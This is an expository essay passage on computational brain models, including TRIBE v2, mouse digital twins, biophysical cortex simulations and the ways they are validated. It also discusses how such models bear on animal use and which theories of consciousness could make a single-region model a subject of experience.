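Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) reports a dataset of more than 700 volunteers and calls the model a "digital twin of human neural activity". However, only 25 of the volunteers supplied the main training data, about 450 hours. Researchers used the other 695 for testing and for fitting the model to new people. For an unseen subject, the model predicts an average response, so it is not a twin of anyone in particular. It becomes a twin in the stricter sense when researchers fit it to at most an hour of that person's scans.

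The average is still useful. In the test data with the clearest signal, TRIBE v2's predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response. The median participant's own scan had about half that correlation with the average, because one person's scan contains noise and individual quirks that averaging mostly removes. The model also reproduced several classic findings, including which areas respond most to faces, places, bodies and written words. Its accuracy in subcortical regions was a third to a half of its accuracy in the cortex.

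d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the video features over all positions in the picture to save memory, which discarded information about where things are. They expected this to reduce accuracy in early visual areas, where neighbouring points respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Strawa (2026) measured the effect in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*. He ran the standard mapping stimuli, such as rotating wedges and flickering patterns on one side of the screen, through the model and analysed the predicted scans as if they came from a person.

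In a real brain, each half of the visual field activates the visual cortex on the opposite side. TRIBE v2 showed no reliable sign of this, and no map of direction within the visual field. Strawa's method is unlikely to be at fault, because he had first tested it on an artificial model with a known map and it recovered that map almost perfectly. TRIBE v2 also had no map of sound frequency, even though its audio features were not averaged over frequency. Strawa suggests that training mostly on speech and film sound may be the reason. But when he compared moving with static dots, the model responded in the right place. Of the 1% of cortical points with the strongest preference for motion, 22% were in MT+, a motion area that makes up only 0.42% of the cortex. The share fell to about 11% when he left out the silent audio track, still far above chance.

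This audit is a preprint by one researcher, but its main negative result is what one would expect from the model's design. It also shows that a model can cover a brain region without capturing basic features of how that region responds. TRIBE v2 includes human V1, but its predictions there don't distinguish left from right. The mouse twin covers a much smaller piece of brain but does capture which part of the screen a selective neuron responds to.

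The model also handles time differently from a brain. It carries nothing from one 100-second window to the next, and its audio features include information about sounds that the listener hasn't heard yet. It also treats the brain as a passive observer, as d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge, and leaves out touch, smell and balance.

### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

A much larger project of this kind began in November 2026. Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging data from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is an average of 140 hours per person, and around 30 times as many hours as TRIBE v2's training data. Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, reported on 11 November that the team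 was still waiting for approval from an ethics board to recruit participants. (Meta funds a separate "Digital Brain Project" on human vision, which Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes as a collaboration with Western University and the University of Glasgow.)

Participants will have their brains scanned in two ways. A powerful type of fMRI locates activity to within about a millimetre but is slow. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which uses a wearable helmet to measure the magnetic fields that neurons produce, tracks activity by the millisecond but locates it poorly. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model that has to match both kinds of recording and people's behaviour will have a finer resolution than either recording. The team expects it to rival recordings from inside the skull.

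This hypothesis is bold because many patterns of neural activity could produce the same scan, and a second type of scan rules out some of them but may leave more than one. The team plans to test the model on new conditions, on other groups' data and against simpler models. Testing the hypothesis itself would require comparing the model's fine detail with electrode recordings, for example from patients who have electrodes for medical reasons.

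The team also wants to predict what happens when someone disturbs brain activity. Daniel Yamins, a member of the team, gives the example of finding where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. Ordinary recordings may not be enough to make such predictions. Suppose regions A and B are always active together because a third region drives both. A model in which A drives B could fit the recordings equally well, but would wrongly predict that stimulating A activates B.

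### Models with simulated circuits

Some models of brain scans do contain a mechanism that researchers can disturb, though a coarse one. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* reports on personal models of 6,986 people, some healthy and some with dementia. Each model has 90 connected regions, each with one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. Researchers adjusted each model until its simulated fMRI signals matched that person's resting scan. In a comparison of about 2,000 participants, the personal models matched the scans 12% better on average than models of the whole group.

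The researchers checked the settings against grey matter volume, which they hadn't used in the fitting. In more than 90% of the participants they checked, a region's volume correlated positively with the settings that control how excitable it is. The average correlation was only 0.27, though, so the settings give at best a rough picture of the tissue. They also describe whole populations of cells, so a user can weaken inhibition in a region but can't remove a single cell.

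Biophysical simulations go down to the cells. In the standard textbook form, the electrical voltage V across a patch of a neuron's membrane changes according to

C dV/dt = Σ gₖ(Eₖ − V) + I

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current that flows in from neighbouring parts of the cell. Each type of channel in the membrane has a conductance gₖ, which is larger when more of the channels are open, and pulls the voltage towards its own value Eₖ. If the voltage rises far enough, the neuron fires a spike. The spike opens channels at its synapses on other neurons, which changes their conductances and so their voltages. The computer repeats this calculation in very small time steps, starting each one from the voltages and conductances at the end of the last.

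Because the cells affect one another, a researcher can silence one and see how the rest of the simulated circuit reacts. The simulation's state also persists and changes without input from a recording. In 2020 the Allen Institute published a simulation of this kind for mouse V1, with about 230,000 neurons. The 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex on Fugaku had over 40 times as many neurons and averaged about 2,600 synapses per neuron.

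Unlike a twin, neither simulation needs to be trained on thousands of neurons' responses to films. The Fugaku model draws on the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of connections between areas, according to SciTechDaily. Those data come from many animals, and the builders must infer most individual connections. The model also needs a lot of computing power. It runs on Fugaku, a supercomputer that can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations a second.

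The researchers hope to use the simulation to study how seizures spread or how Alzheimer's disease damages networks. For this, the circuit must be accurate in the features that affect these processes, and realistic-looking cells don't guarantee that. If the inferred synapses are too strong, for example, activity may spread through the model when it would die out in a mouse. A digital twin is probably better for predicting how a particular mouse's neurons respond to a film, since it is trained directly to predict such responses.

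### Coverage and causal detail

The table compares the models. "Circuits" here means simulated connections between parts of the brain, which a user could alter to see what happens.

| Model | What an output represents | What carries over in time | Data | Coverage | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse twin | One excitatory neuron | Contents of the core's memory units | 900 minutes from eight mice, plus recordings of each new mouse | Part of mouse visual cortex | None |
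| OmniMouse | One excitatory neuron, or a measure of behaviour | Nothing beyond a two-second window | 323 sessions with 73 mice | Part of mouse visual cortex | None |
| Compact macaque model | One neuron | Nothing needed for single pictures | Responses to selected photographs | Macaque visual cortex, including V4 | None |
| TRIBE v2 | A point on the cortex or a small block below it | Nothing beyond a 100-second window | About 450 hours of fMRI from 25 people | Human cortex and eight subcortical regions | None |
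| Stanford model (planned) | fMRI and MEG signals, and behaviour | Not yet known | About 14,000 hours from roughly 100 people | Whole human brain | Not yet known |
| Personal 90-region models | Average activity of a region | Activity of each population | A resting fMRI scan of each person | 90 regions of the human brain | Between whole populations |
| Allen V1 model | One simulated neuron | Voltages and synaptic conductances | Measurements of cells and wiring | Mouse V1 | Between neurons |
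| Fugaku simulation | One simulated neuron | Voltages and synaptic conductances | Databases of cell types and connections | Mouse cortex, 86 regions | Between neurons |

Coverage and causal detail vary independently. The mouse twin and the Allen V1 model both cover a small part of the brain, but only the V1 model includes circuits. TRIBE v2 and the Fugaku simulation both span a cortex, but only the simulation includes circuits. Neither property determines predictive accuracy: the compact macaque model predicts well without broad coverage or causal detail, and a simulation with both can still get a particular animal's responses wrong.

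In a review described in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues argue that measurement limits complete brain models more than computing power does. Electron microscopy shows individual synapses, but only in small pieces of dead tissue, while scans of living people cover the whole brain but don't show cells. Zhang and colleagues propose rating models by how much biological information constrains them instead of by how many neurons they contain. On that scale, adding more simulated neurons with guessed connections would not bring a model closer to emulation. They suggest a hybrid model that combines detailed maps of small samples, statistics about typical circuits and scans of the individual.

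Researchers disagree about whether prediction alone can lead to an understanding of the brain. In November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Brunton and Patrick Mineault on this question, in which they also discussed whether such understanding requires a model of the body. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) notes that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in large predictive models. A builder can choose a model before the debate is resolved, because the choice depends on the experiment. Predictive models suit questions about which stimuli activate which neurons or areas. Questions about cutting a connection or silencing a cell require a simulation that includes that connection or cell, and evidence that the simulation responds as the real brain does.

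For the moral argument, how much of the brain a model covers is a poor guide to whether it could have experiences. TRIBE v2 can reproduce how people's brain scans differ between sentences about emotional pain and sentences about physical pain. It does this by applying fitted weights to features of the sentences, without simulating the circuits that make pain hurt. The Allen V1 model covers a single region but simulates the interactions between its neurons. If consciousness depends on a system's internal computation, the Allen model may deserve closer scrutiny than TRIBE v2, even though TRIBE v2 spans the human cortex.

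## Testing what the model reproduces and which experiments it can replace

How good a model has to be depends on its intended use, and the field has no agreed set of tests. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, discuss software copies of whole people. They find no standard tests for either a network's activity or a person's abilities, and they regard even a comprehensive set as necessary but not sufficient to show that a copy is faithful.

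Researchers have tested models of single brain regions in several ways. The easiest test is to predict recordings left out of the training data. Predicting responses to new kinds of stimulus is harder, and designing an image that has the intended effect on a living animal is harder still. A model can pass all these tests and still process information quite differently from the brain, so some researchers also compare its internal activity with that of real neurons. The hardest test is to predict the effects of silencing or stimulating neurons.

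### Prediction and its shortcuts

The mouse twin predicts responses to new films well, but new films resemble the training films, so a model can score well by relying on regularities that happen to hold in both. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, give the example of Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Critics found that it sometimes predicts the choices accurately without any information about the task, by using patterns in the sequence of earlier choices, which can't be how the participants made their decisions.

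Testing a model on new kinds of stimulus exposes some of these shortcuts. Strawa's flickering patterns showed that TRIBE v2 barely distinguishes left from right, while the mouse twin did much better with unfamiliar dots and stripes. But researchers choose the test stimuli in advance, and they may not think of the ones on which the model would fail.

### Inception loops

An algorithm can search for more revealing stimuli. Walker and colleagues (2019) introduced this approach in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. They wanted to know which image makes a given neuron in mouse V1 respond most strongly. Nobody can show a mouse every possible image, so they let a model do the searching:

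1. Record thousands of neurons while the mouse looks at natural images.
2. Train a network to predict each neuron's response to any image.
3. Use the network to design an image for one neuron.
4. Show that image to the same mouse and record the same neuron.

The design step starts from a random image x. The computer works out how the neuron's predicted response r would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and then adjusts all the pixels in the direction that increases the response:

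x(new) = x + η ∂r/∂x

The number η sets the size of each adjustment. The algorithm also limits the image's overall contrast, because otherwise it could increase the response just by raising the contrast. It repeats the adjustment until the predicted response stops rising. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but changes the weights instead of the image.

Walker and colleagues called the result the neuron's most exciting input. Many of these images had corners, checkerboards or other complex features, unlike the small patch of stripes with fading edges that textbooks usually describe as the ideal stimulus for a V1 neuron. When the researchers showed the images to the mice, the neurons responded more strongly than they did to control images, which confirmed the model's new prediction about V1.

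This test is stricter than ordinary prediction because the search tends to find the model's mistakes. If a network wrongly predicts that an odd texture excites a neuron, the algorithm may well select that texture, and the real neuron won't respond to it. Natural films would probably never contain the texture, so the mistake would go unnoticed.

However, an inception loop tests only the strongest response. Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues describe a more complete version in the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026). They note that hundreds of models predict responses in primate visual cortex about equally well. They used leading models to design series of images, each intended to take one neuron through 11 firing rates, some far outside its normal range. When the team showed these images to monkeys, models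 with similar prediction scores differed in how well they controlled the neurons. Targeting particular firing rates can also expose errors of scale, which normalised correlation does not detect.

### Comparing the model's insides with the cortex

All of these tests concern outputs. A model is an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense only if its internal rule F also matches the brain's rule f. Researchers don't know f, but they can check whether activity inside the model resembles activity in the brain.

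Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, did this for the attention version of the mouse twin by treating its artificial units as a physiologist would treat neurons. They showed the twin 88 moving patterns, including stripes and flowing dots, noted how the units at each stage responded, and compared the results with existing recordings from mouse retina and V1.

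One of their measures, representational similarity analysis, avoids having to match each unit to a neuron. For every pair of stimuli, it measures how differently the units respond to the two. It does the same for the neurons and then checks whether the same pairs come out as similar or different. Averaged over this and three other measures, the similarity scores were:

| Compared with | Encoder layers | Recurrent stage | Readout features | Final output |
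|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.26–0.33 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| V1 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The recurrent stage was the most similar to V1. It was also more similar to the retina than the encoder was, even though the encoder comes first in the model, as the retina does in the visual system.

Bertram and colleagues also followed the activity over time. In V1, the combined activity of all the neurons follows a different path for each kind of stimulus. The twin's later stages showed a similar pattern, but its encoder did not. The paths crossed more often in the brain recordings than in the twin, which may mean that the brain's dynamics are more complex, though noise in the recordings could also contribute.

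The readout was much less like the cortex. The features it draws on fell into separate clusters with nearly identical responses within each, whereas the responses of V1 neurons vary smoothly from one neuron to the next. Some of this clustering follows from the design, because a convolution in effect makes many copies of each unit. The twin's final outputs did vary smoothly, but too many of them were brief bursts. The twin seems to produce the variety of real neurons at the last step, by mixing many standardised features.

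In an earlier version of the study reported in *Manifolds and Modules*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) also found encoder units that responded strongly to every stimulus, unlike anything in the retina. They traced these units to padding, the margin that software adds around an image so that filters can work at its edges.

The study tested only one model with a restricted set of stimuli, and the brain recordings came from other mice. The slow imaging used to collect the twin's training data may partly explain its unrealistic timing. Bertram and colleagues propose adding recurrence to the early stages and using fewer, more mixed features in the readout. These changes might make the twin's predictions less accurate. An earlier study by Liscai and colleagues found that making a twin's outputs more like V1 as a population reduced its predictive accuracy.

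Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, tested whether models with similar prediction scores also resemble each other internally. They trained eight models, differing only in the visual encoder, on the same V1 recordings from three mice running freely in an arena. They then froze each network and tested how well a simple classifier could use its internal activity to identify the angle of a striped pattern, detect a faint target or tell which way dots were moving.

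Two of the designs had almost the same prediction scores, 0.527 and 0.533, and supported almost the same accuracy in detecting faint targets. But the classifier picked the correct angle from eight options 78% of the time using the first network and 61% using the second. A researcher studying how V1 represents angles could reach different conclusions depending on which network she used, and she couldn't tell from the prediction scores that the networks differed in this way.

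Prediction scores weren't irrelevant, though. Across the eight designs, better predictors tended to support better target detection (a correlation of 0.88) and better identification of angles (0.79). The trend for motion was weaker and not statistically significant. Lima and colleagues also measured how widely the activity was spread across different patterns. They ranked the patterns by how much of the variation each one accounts for, and fitted a curve in which the k-th pattern's share is proportional to

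k^(−α)

For mouse V1, α is about 1, so the 100th pattern accounts for a tenth as much variation as the 10th. If α were 2, it would account for only a hundredth as much. The networks generally had higher values than V1, meaning that a few patterns dominated their activity, but the networks that predicted better had values closer to V1's. The sample was small, with eight designs from one family, but the results suggest that a good prediction score is some evidence that a network's internal activity resembles the cortex's, though far from enough to establish it.

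Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar tested whether neurons can predict a network's features, the reverse of the usual test, according to Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente* (2026). They compared networks trained to recognise objects, rather than to predict neurons, with recordings from 288 sites in the visual cortex of two macaques. The networks predicted the neurons reasonably well, but the neurons could not predict many of the networks' features. Each monkey's neurons could predict the other's, so the method seems sound. Larger networks predicted the neurons better, but their features were harder to predict from the neurons. The same test would be useful on fitted twins, whose internal features may also include some with no counterpart in the brain, such as the padding units.

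### Interventions, learning, lesions and drugs

A shared input can mislead a model about interventions, as in the example of two regions driven by a third, and a small calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose neurons A and B both receive an input C, and each also has independent noise:

A = C + e₁

B = C + e₂

Let C and both noise terms vary around zero with a variance of 1. The best prediction of B from A is then B = A/2. This works well as long as a researcher only observes the neurons. If she instead uses a laser to raise A by 2, the model predicts that B will rise by 1, but B won't change.

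OmniMouse could make this mistake. A user could increase the neural activity values in its input and see what it predicts for other neurons. But it learned from ordinary recordings, so to trust the prediction, the user would need recordings from mice in which someone had stimulated those neurons. The twin doesn't take neural activity as input. Bertram and colleagues accept that a model can predict well without resembling the brain internally, but say that a twin used to study interventions needs enough internal resemblance.

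The twin does not reproduce learning because its weights stay fixed after fitting. Showing a mouse the same film a thousand times might well change its synapses, but it would not change the twin's weights. Researchers could fit one twin before a mouse learns a task and another afterwards. Comparing the two would describe what had changed without predicting it, and researchers would still have to train the mouse.

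The twin can't replace lesion experiments because it has no part that corresponds to the tissue a researcher would damage.

The twin also does not represent the receptors on which drugs act. Its only information about the mouse's internal state comes from running speed and the pupil. If a researcher gave the mouse eye drops that widen the pupil, the twin would probably predict the activity of a more alert animal, even if the mouse were no more alert.

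In a biophysical simulation, a user can delete cells, reduce the conductance of a channel that a drug blocks, or add rules for how synapses change with experience. The simulation then has to behave like the real circuit. Linssen and Koene list ways to check this, such as comparing firing rates, the intervals between spikes, correlations between neurons and responses to outside stimuli. They also warn that if the simulation's time steps are too long, its neurons may fire in sync when they shouldn't. A user studying seizures, which involve excessive synchrony, could mistake this error for a real effect.

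Most of the behavioural tests that Linssen and Koene propose, such as mazes and memory tasks, need more than one region, but a few suit a single region. For example, researchers have used visual acuity tests to compare detailed and simplified versions of a large V1 simulation. But normal activity and good acuity don't guarantee that the simulation will respond correctly to a lesion or a drug. The most direct way to find out is to compare it with animals given the same lesion or drug.

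### Discoveries made with the models

Despite these limits, the models have helped with some discoveries. One concerns the "like connects to like" wiring rule, under which neurons with similar responses are more likely to have synapses between them. Neuroscientists already had evidence for this rule among excitatory neurons in V1. Ding and colleagues used the twin of the MICrONS mouse and the map of its wiring to test how widely it holds.

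Raw recordings mix a neuron's position with its feature weights, but the twin's readout separates them, so Ding and colleagues could measure how similar two neurons were in each. Neurons can connect only where their fibres come close, so the team also compared connected pairs with pairs whose fibres passed near each other without forming a synapse.

The rule held within and between the layers and visual areas the team studied, including in connections from higher areas back to V1. Even after the team accounted for how close the fibres came, similarity in features helped predict which neurons were connected, but similarity in location did not. Neurons receiving input from the same cell were also more alike than the pairwise rule alone would predict. The team used the twin to get a cleaner description of what each neuron does and electron microscopy to map the wiring.

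*Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity* (Bauer et al., 2026) used recordings of mouse neurons and a model that predicts their activity to reconstruct the films the mice had watched. The method resembles an inception loop but has a different goal. The computer takes a candidate film, predicts the neural activity it would cause, compares this with the recording, and adjusts the film's pixels to reduce the difference.

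Bauer et al. could reconstruct a ten-second film at 30 frames a second from a single showing. The brightness of the reconstructed pixels correlated with the original at 0.57. Earlier reconstructions of still images from awake mice had reached 0.24, although the comparison is a little uneven because neighbouring frames of a film contain information about one another. Reconstruction quality depended heavily on recording many neurons and combining several models. eLife's reviewers considered the evidence convincing, but noted that the aim was better reconstruction, not a better theory of the brain.

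The result shows that the recorded neurons carry a good deal of information about the film, but not how the mouse uses that information or what it experiences.

### Prediction and understanding

Serre and Pavlick doubt that accurate predictions will explain the brain by themselves. They compare predictive models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets using circles on circles, called epicycles, although its account of the solar system was false. They acknowledge that the mouse twin contains information about cell types and wiring, but say that this falls short of revealing how the circuit computes. Even a model whose output nobody could tell apart from an animal's would, in their view, have passed only a test of prediction. (They wrongly describe the twin as a transformer trained to fill in missing data, but their argument doesn't depend on this.)

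A recent experiment supports the comparison with astronomy. According to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of orbits using Newton's laws and trained a transformer on them. The transformer predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. But when the team trained it further to infer the forces, it gave a different law of gravity depending on which part of the data they examined. Such a model can predict where a planet will appear but can't help send a rocket to the moon.

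The essay contrasts this with the work of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who described the spike with four variables. Their equations predict the spike's shape and explain it by sodium flowing into the cell quickly and potassium flowing out slowly. People can remember an explanation this short, work through it in their heads and apply it to new cases.

The law that Vafa's transformer missed was already known, but nobody knows whether V1, or the cortex in general, has a comparably short explanation. The Transmitter's essay *Why neural foundation models work* argues that these models can learn from many animals at once because the activity patterns of neural populations are similar across animals. That suggests there are general rules to find. But the essay also says the models may have too many parameters for anyone to extract those rules, and compares them to a map in a Jorge Luis Borges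 story that is accurate but useless because it is as large as the empire it shows.

Brunton and Mineault's debate, reported in The Transmitter, concerns the same issue. They also debate whether understanding the brain requires a model of the body. One could argue that a network with enough data can learn the body's effects without representing the body. According to the essay on foundation models, this probably wouldn't work in practice, because the effects depend on attention, the state of the body and perhaps the animal's whole life. The usual solution is only partial. The mouse twin, for example, represents the body only by eye position, pupil size and running speed.

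Serre and Pavlick seem right that prediction isn't explanation. The networks that Lima and colleagues compared can't all be correct accounts of V1, although some of them predict it equally well. Predictive models can still help with explanation. The wiring rule is a short, general statement about the cortex, and Ding and colleagues established how widely it holds by asking a precise question and combining a twin with independent evidence about anatomy.

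Another article in The Transmitter recommends using pretrained AI models in roughly this way, as "model organisms" to experiment on, not as finished models of the brain. Researchers can measure and alter every unit in a network, which they can't do in a mouse, so they can develop hypotheses with few resources. They then need to test those hypotheses in an animal to find out whether they apply beyond the network.

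Some applications may not need an explanation. If a model reliably finds a pattern of stimulation that stops seizures, patients will benefit even if no one understands why it works. But the model would have to predict the effects of stimulation correctly, and a model trained only on undisturbed brains has not been shown to do so.

### Animals used and animals spared

A twin is more likely to reduce the use of animals in research than to end it, because its predictions need to be confirmed in living brains. In IBM's *The brain in the machine*, Jean-Rémi King and others who work on TRIBE v2, a model of human brain scans, likewise say that its predictions still need to be tested experimentally, and Takuya Ito of IBM Research sees such models as a way to produce hypotheses faster.

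The number of animals used for training is known. The original twin study used 14 mice, eight of them for the foundation core, and OmniMouse used 73. The number spared is much harder to establish, because it depends on experiments that never took place. A simple calculation shows what one would need to know. Let T be the number of animals used to build the model, a the number that a typical later study would have used without it, and c the number that the study still needs to confirm the model's predictions. The number of studies needed to break even is

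n = T / (a − c)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model reduces the number of mice needed for a study from six to two. The original twin would then make up for the mice used to build it after four studies, and OmniMouse after 19. If confirming the predictions takes as many animals as the original experiment would have, the model saves no animals.

Some studies need no new animals. Bertram and colleagues used the published twin and existing recordings, and Lima and colleagues trained their networks on public data from three mice. These studies reduced animal use only if the researchers would otherwise have used more animals. Any reduction is also partly due to the teams that shared their recordings, since other researchers can reuse the data without using a twin.

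If researchers run as many simulated experiments as Tolias expects, they may find so many promising ideas to check that laboratories could even use more mice than before. Larger models can also require more animal recordings for little benefit. OmniMouse gained so little from its extra recording sessions that a laboratory seeking another small improvement should ask whether any planned experiment needs it.

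Digital twins can reduce animal experimentation most in screening. A researcher who wants to know which of ten thousand images most excites a neuron can try them all on the twin and show the mouse only a few. This can spare the mouse many hours with its head fixed in place, even when it doesn't reduce the number of mice. Twins help much less with studies of learning, lesions and drugs, because they cannot simulate the changes those studies examine.

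## Deciding which brain parts could make a subject of experience

The moral argument for modelling only one brain region assumes that a single region is not a subject of experience. Whether this is true of the visual cortex depends on what consciousness requires, and neuroscientists disagree about that. Some think feedback within the visual cortex is enough for visual experience. Others think the cortex can't produce experience without the thalamus, or that the brainstem can produce it without the cortex.

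A modeller could turn any of these views into a content limit, a rule about which brain parts a model may contain. Such a rule prevents experience only if the part it excludes is necessary for consciousness. Leaving out the brainstem, for example, would not reassure somebody who thinks visual cortex is sufficient on its own. Neuroscientists developed most of these theories to explain living brains, so applying them to software usually requires assuming that computational functionalism is true.

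### Theories that centre on the cortex

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires the smallest part of the brain. When an image reaches the eye, activity first sweeps forward through the visual areas in about a tenth of a second. Neurons respond to edges, motion and even faces during this sweep, but Lamme (2006), in *Towards a True Neural Stance on Consciousness*, holds that none of this activity is conscious. On his view, experience begins when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones and the areas start to influence each other. This exchange can stay within sensory cortex, so a person may see something without being able to report it, since reporting involves other areas.

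In *Fast Backprojections from the Motion to the Primary Visual Area Necessary for Visual Awareness*, Pascual-Leone and Walsh (2001) tested the role of feedback in visual experience. A magnetic pulse to the motion area of the visual cortex made people see moving flashes. A second pulse, to the primary visual cortex (V1) a few tens of milliseconds later, disrupted this experience, presumably because it interfered with feedback from the motion area. So feedback to V1 seems to matter when the whole brain is working, but the experiment can't show that the same feedback would be enough in a piece of cortex on its own.

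If Lamme is right, a faithful working copy of V1 and its neighbours might have visual experience even without the rest of the brain. That depends largely on whether simulated feedback counts. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals*, a 2013 review, follows Ned Block in listing Lamme's theory among the "biological" ones, which identify consciousness with particular biological states of the brain. Software may not qualify on that reading, though it might on a functional one. Both the Allen Institute's V1 simulation and the core of the mouse twin contain recurrence, but neither clearly has the kind Lamme describes, because the V1 simulation has no higher areas to send signals back and the twin's encoder passes signals only forward. Researchers have derived indicators from these theories that allow a closer check.

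Global workspace theory requires much more. Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that many specialised processes work unconsciously and in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene and others later identified this workspace with a network that includes the higher sensory areas, the parietal cortex and especially the prefrontal cortex. They call the sudden amplification of a signal across this network "ignition". Visual cortex carries out specialised processing, so a model of it alone would have no workspace to broadcast its results to and, on this theory, would not be conscious.

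Proponents of higher-order theories reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person also represents herself as being in it. In David Rosenthal's version, someone who consciously sees red also has a thought, usually an unconscious one, that she is seeing red. A model of visual cortex represents stripes and edges, but it has no obvious way to represent its own states.

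A workspace and a higher-order representation are both functions, so a model that leaves out the prefrontal cortex could still have them. A modeller who connected several sensory models to a shared memory might build a workspace without simulating any frontal tissue.

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi developed, is about physical causes. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it influences itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. To measure this, one looks for the cut through the system that makes the least difference. In simplified form,

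φ = min D(p, p_cut)

Here p describes how the system's present state constrains its past and future states, p_cut describes the same constraints after a cut, and D measures the difference between them. The minimum is over all possible cuts. Suppose two switches copy each other's positions at every step. Blocking the influence in either direction makes a difference, so φ is above zero. If instead the second switch copies the first, but the first responds only to something outside the pair, the second has no influence on the first. Cutting in that direction changes nothing, so φ is zero. By the same reasoning, a network that passes signals only forward is not conscious, however sophisticated its output.

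IIT's proponents expect φ to be highest in a region at the back of the cortex that includes visual areas, so living visual cortex might have some experience on its own. Under IIT, a simulation of it on an ordinary computer would not, because experience depends on how the computer's physical parts influence one another. The transistors in a processor interact according to the chip's design, not the wiring of the simulated neurons. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay and colleagues (2024), including Tononi, describe a small computer that reproduces the behaviour of a highly integrated network without having the same causal structure.

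According to integrated information theory (IIT), whether a system is conscious depends on its physical hardware. Simulating only a patch of cortex instead of a whole brain therefore makes no difference to whether software on an ordinary computer is conscious. Under IIT, a chip whose physical circuits were connected like cortex might be conscious even if it covered only one region.

### Theories that centre on the brainstem

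To decide what to do next, an animal has to combine information about where things are, what its body is doing and what it currently needs. Björn Merker argues in *Consciousness without a Cerebral Cortex* (2007) that structures in the upper brainstem do this, and so give the animal a single point of view on its surroundings. On his account, the cortex adds a great deal of detail, but there is a subject of experience even without it.

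Other neuroscientists reach a similar conclusion by studying feelings. Panksepp's *Affective Neuroscience* (1998) placed raw emotions in circuits deep below the cortex. Electrically stimulating these circuits produces emotional behaviour, and animals will work to turn the stimulation on or off. Solms's *The Hidden Spring* (2021) builds on this, arguing that all consciousness is at root a feeling of how well the body's needs are being met, and that it arises in the upper brainstem, without which the cortex is unconscious. Damasio's *Self Comes to Mind* (2010) also argues that feelings begin in the brainstem, where groups of neurons map the body's internal state, but gives the cortex a larger part in developing them.

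On all four views, a model of visual cortex isn't a subject, because it has no feelings, needs or point of view. A detailed simulation of the upper brainstem would also cover only one region, and a tiny one compared with the cortex. But if Merker or Solms is right, it would be more worrying than a simulation of the entire cortex. Limiting a model to one region is therefore not enough to ensure that it isn't a subject.

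### Loops between the cortex and the thalamus

*The Feasibility of Artificial Consciousness through the Lens of Neuroscience* (Aru, Larkum and Shine, 2023) emphasises the connections between the cortex and the structures below it. It gives a central role to large neurons that have their cell bodies deep in the cortex and their longest branch reaching up to its surface. Signals from the senses arrive mainly near the cell body, while feedback from other areas arrives mainly at the top of the branch. In an awake brain, input at the top can strongly affect whether the cell fires, and parts of the thalamus help to keep the two ends of the neuron coupled.

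Suzuki and Larkum (2020) provided evidence for this in *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*. They used light to stimulate the tops of these branches in mice. The cells fired strongly when the mice were awake, but three anaesthetics blocked the effect. Inactivating part of the thalamus also decoupled the two ends.

On this account, neither a cortex nor a thalamus is enough on its own. The mouse twin has no separate thalamus. The Allen Institute's V1 simulation receives signals from simulated thalamic cells but sends none back, so there is no loop between the two. But a functionalist might reply that the thalamus matters for what it does. If its contribution is to keep the two ends of a neuron coupled, a modeller could do that by fixing one number in each simulated cell, without simulating a thalamus.

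### Living without most of the cortex

Some children are born with almost no cortex, usually because of a stroke or another injury before birth. Doctors have often assumed that they are permanently unaware. Shewmon and colleagues (1999) described four such children, aged 5 to 17, in *Consciousness in Congenitally Decorticate Children*. The children could tell familiar people from strangers, had favourite music, reacted with apparent pleasure or distress and learned simple associations. Merker spent a week with five such children and their families and formed a similar impression, describing them smiling, laughing and becoming upset in ways that fit the situation.

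These observations cover a small number of children, and many come from parents or carers, who know the children well but may read too much into their behaviour. Some of the children also have remnants of cortex, although it is often unclear whether these work. Lamme or Dehaene could accept every observation and still deny that the behaviour is conscious. However, people normally treat this kind of behaviour in a young child as a sign of feeling.

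Researchers can control the damage more precisely in animals. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still eat, mate and play. Panksepp asked 16 students to each watch two rats, one with a cortex and one without, and say which was normal. Twelve picked the rat without a cortex, possibly because it was livelier.

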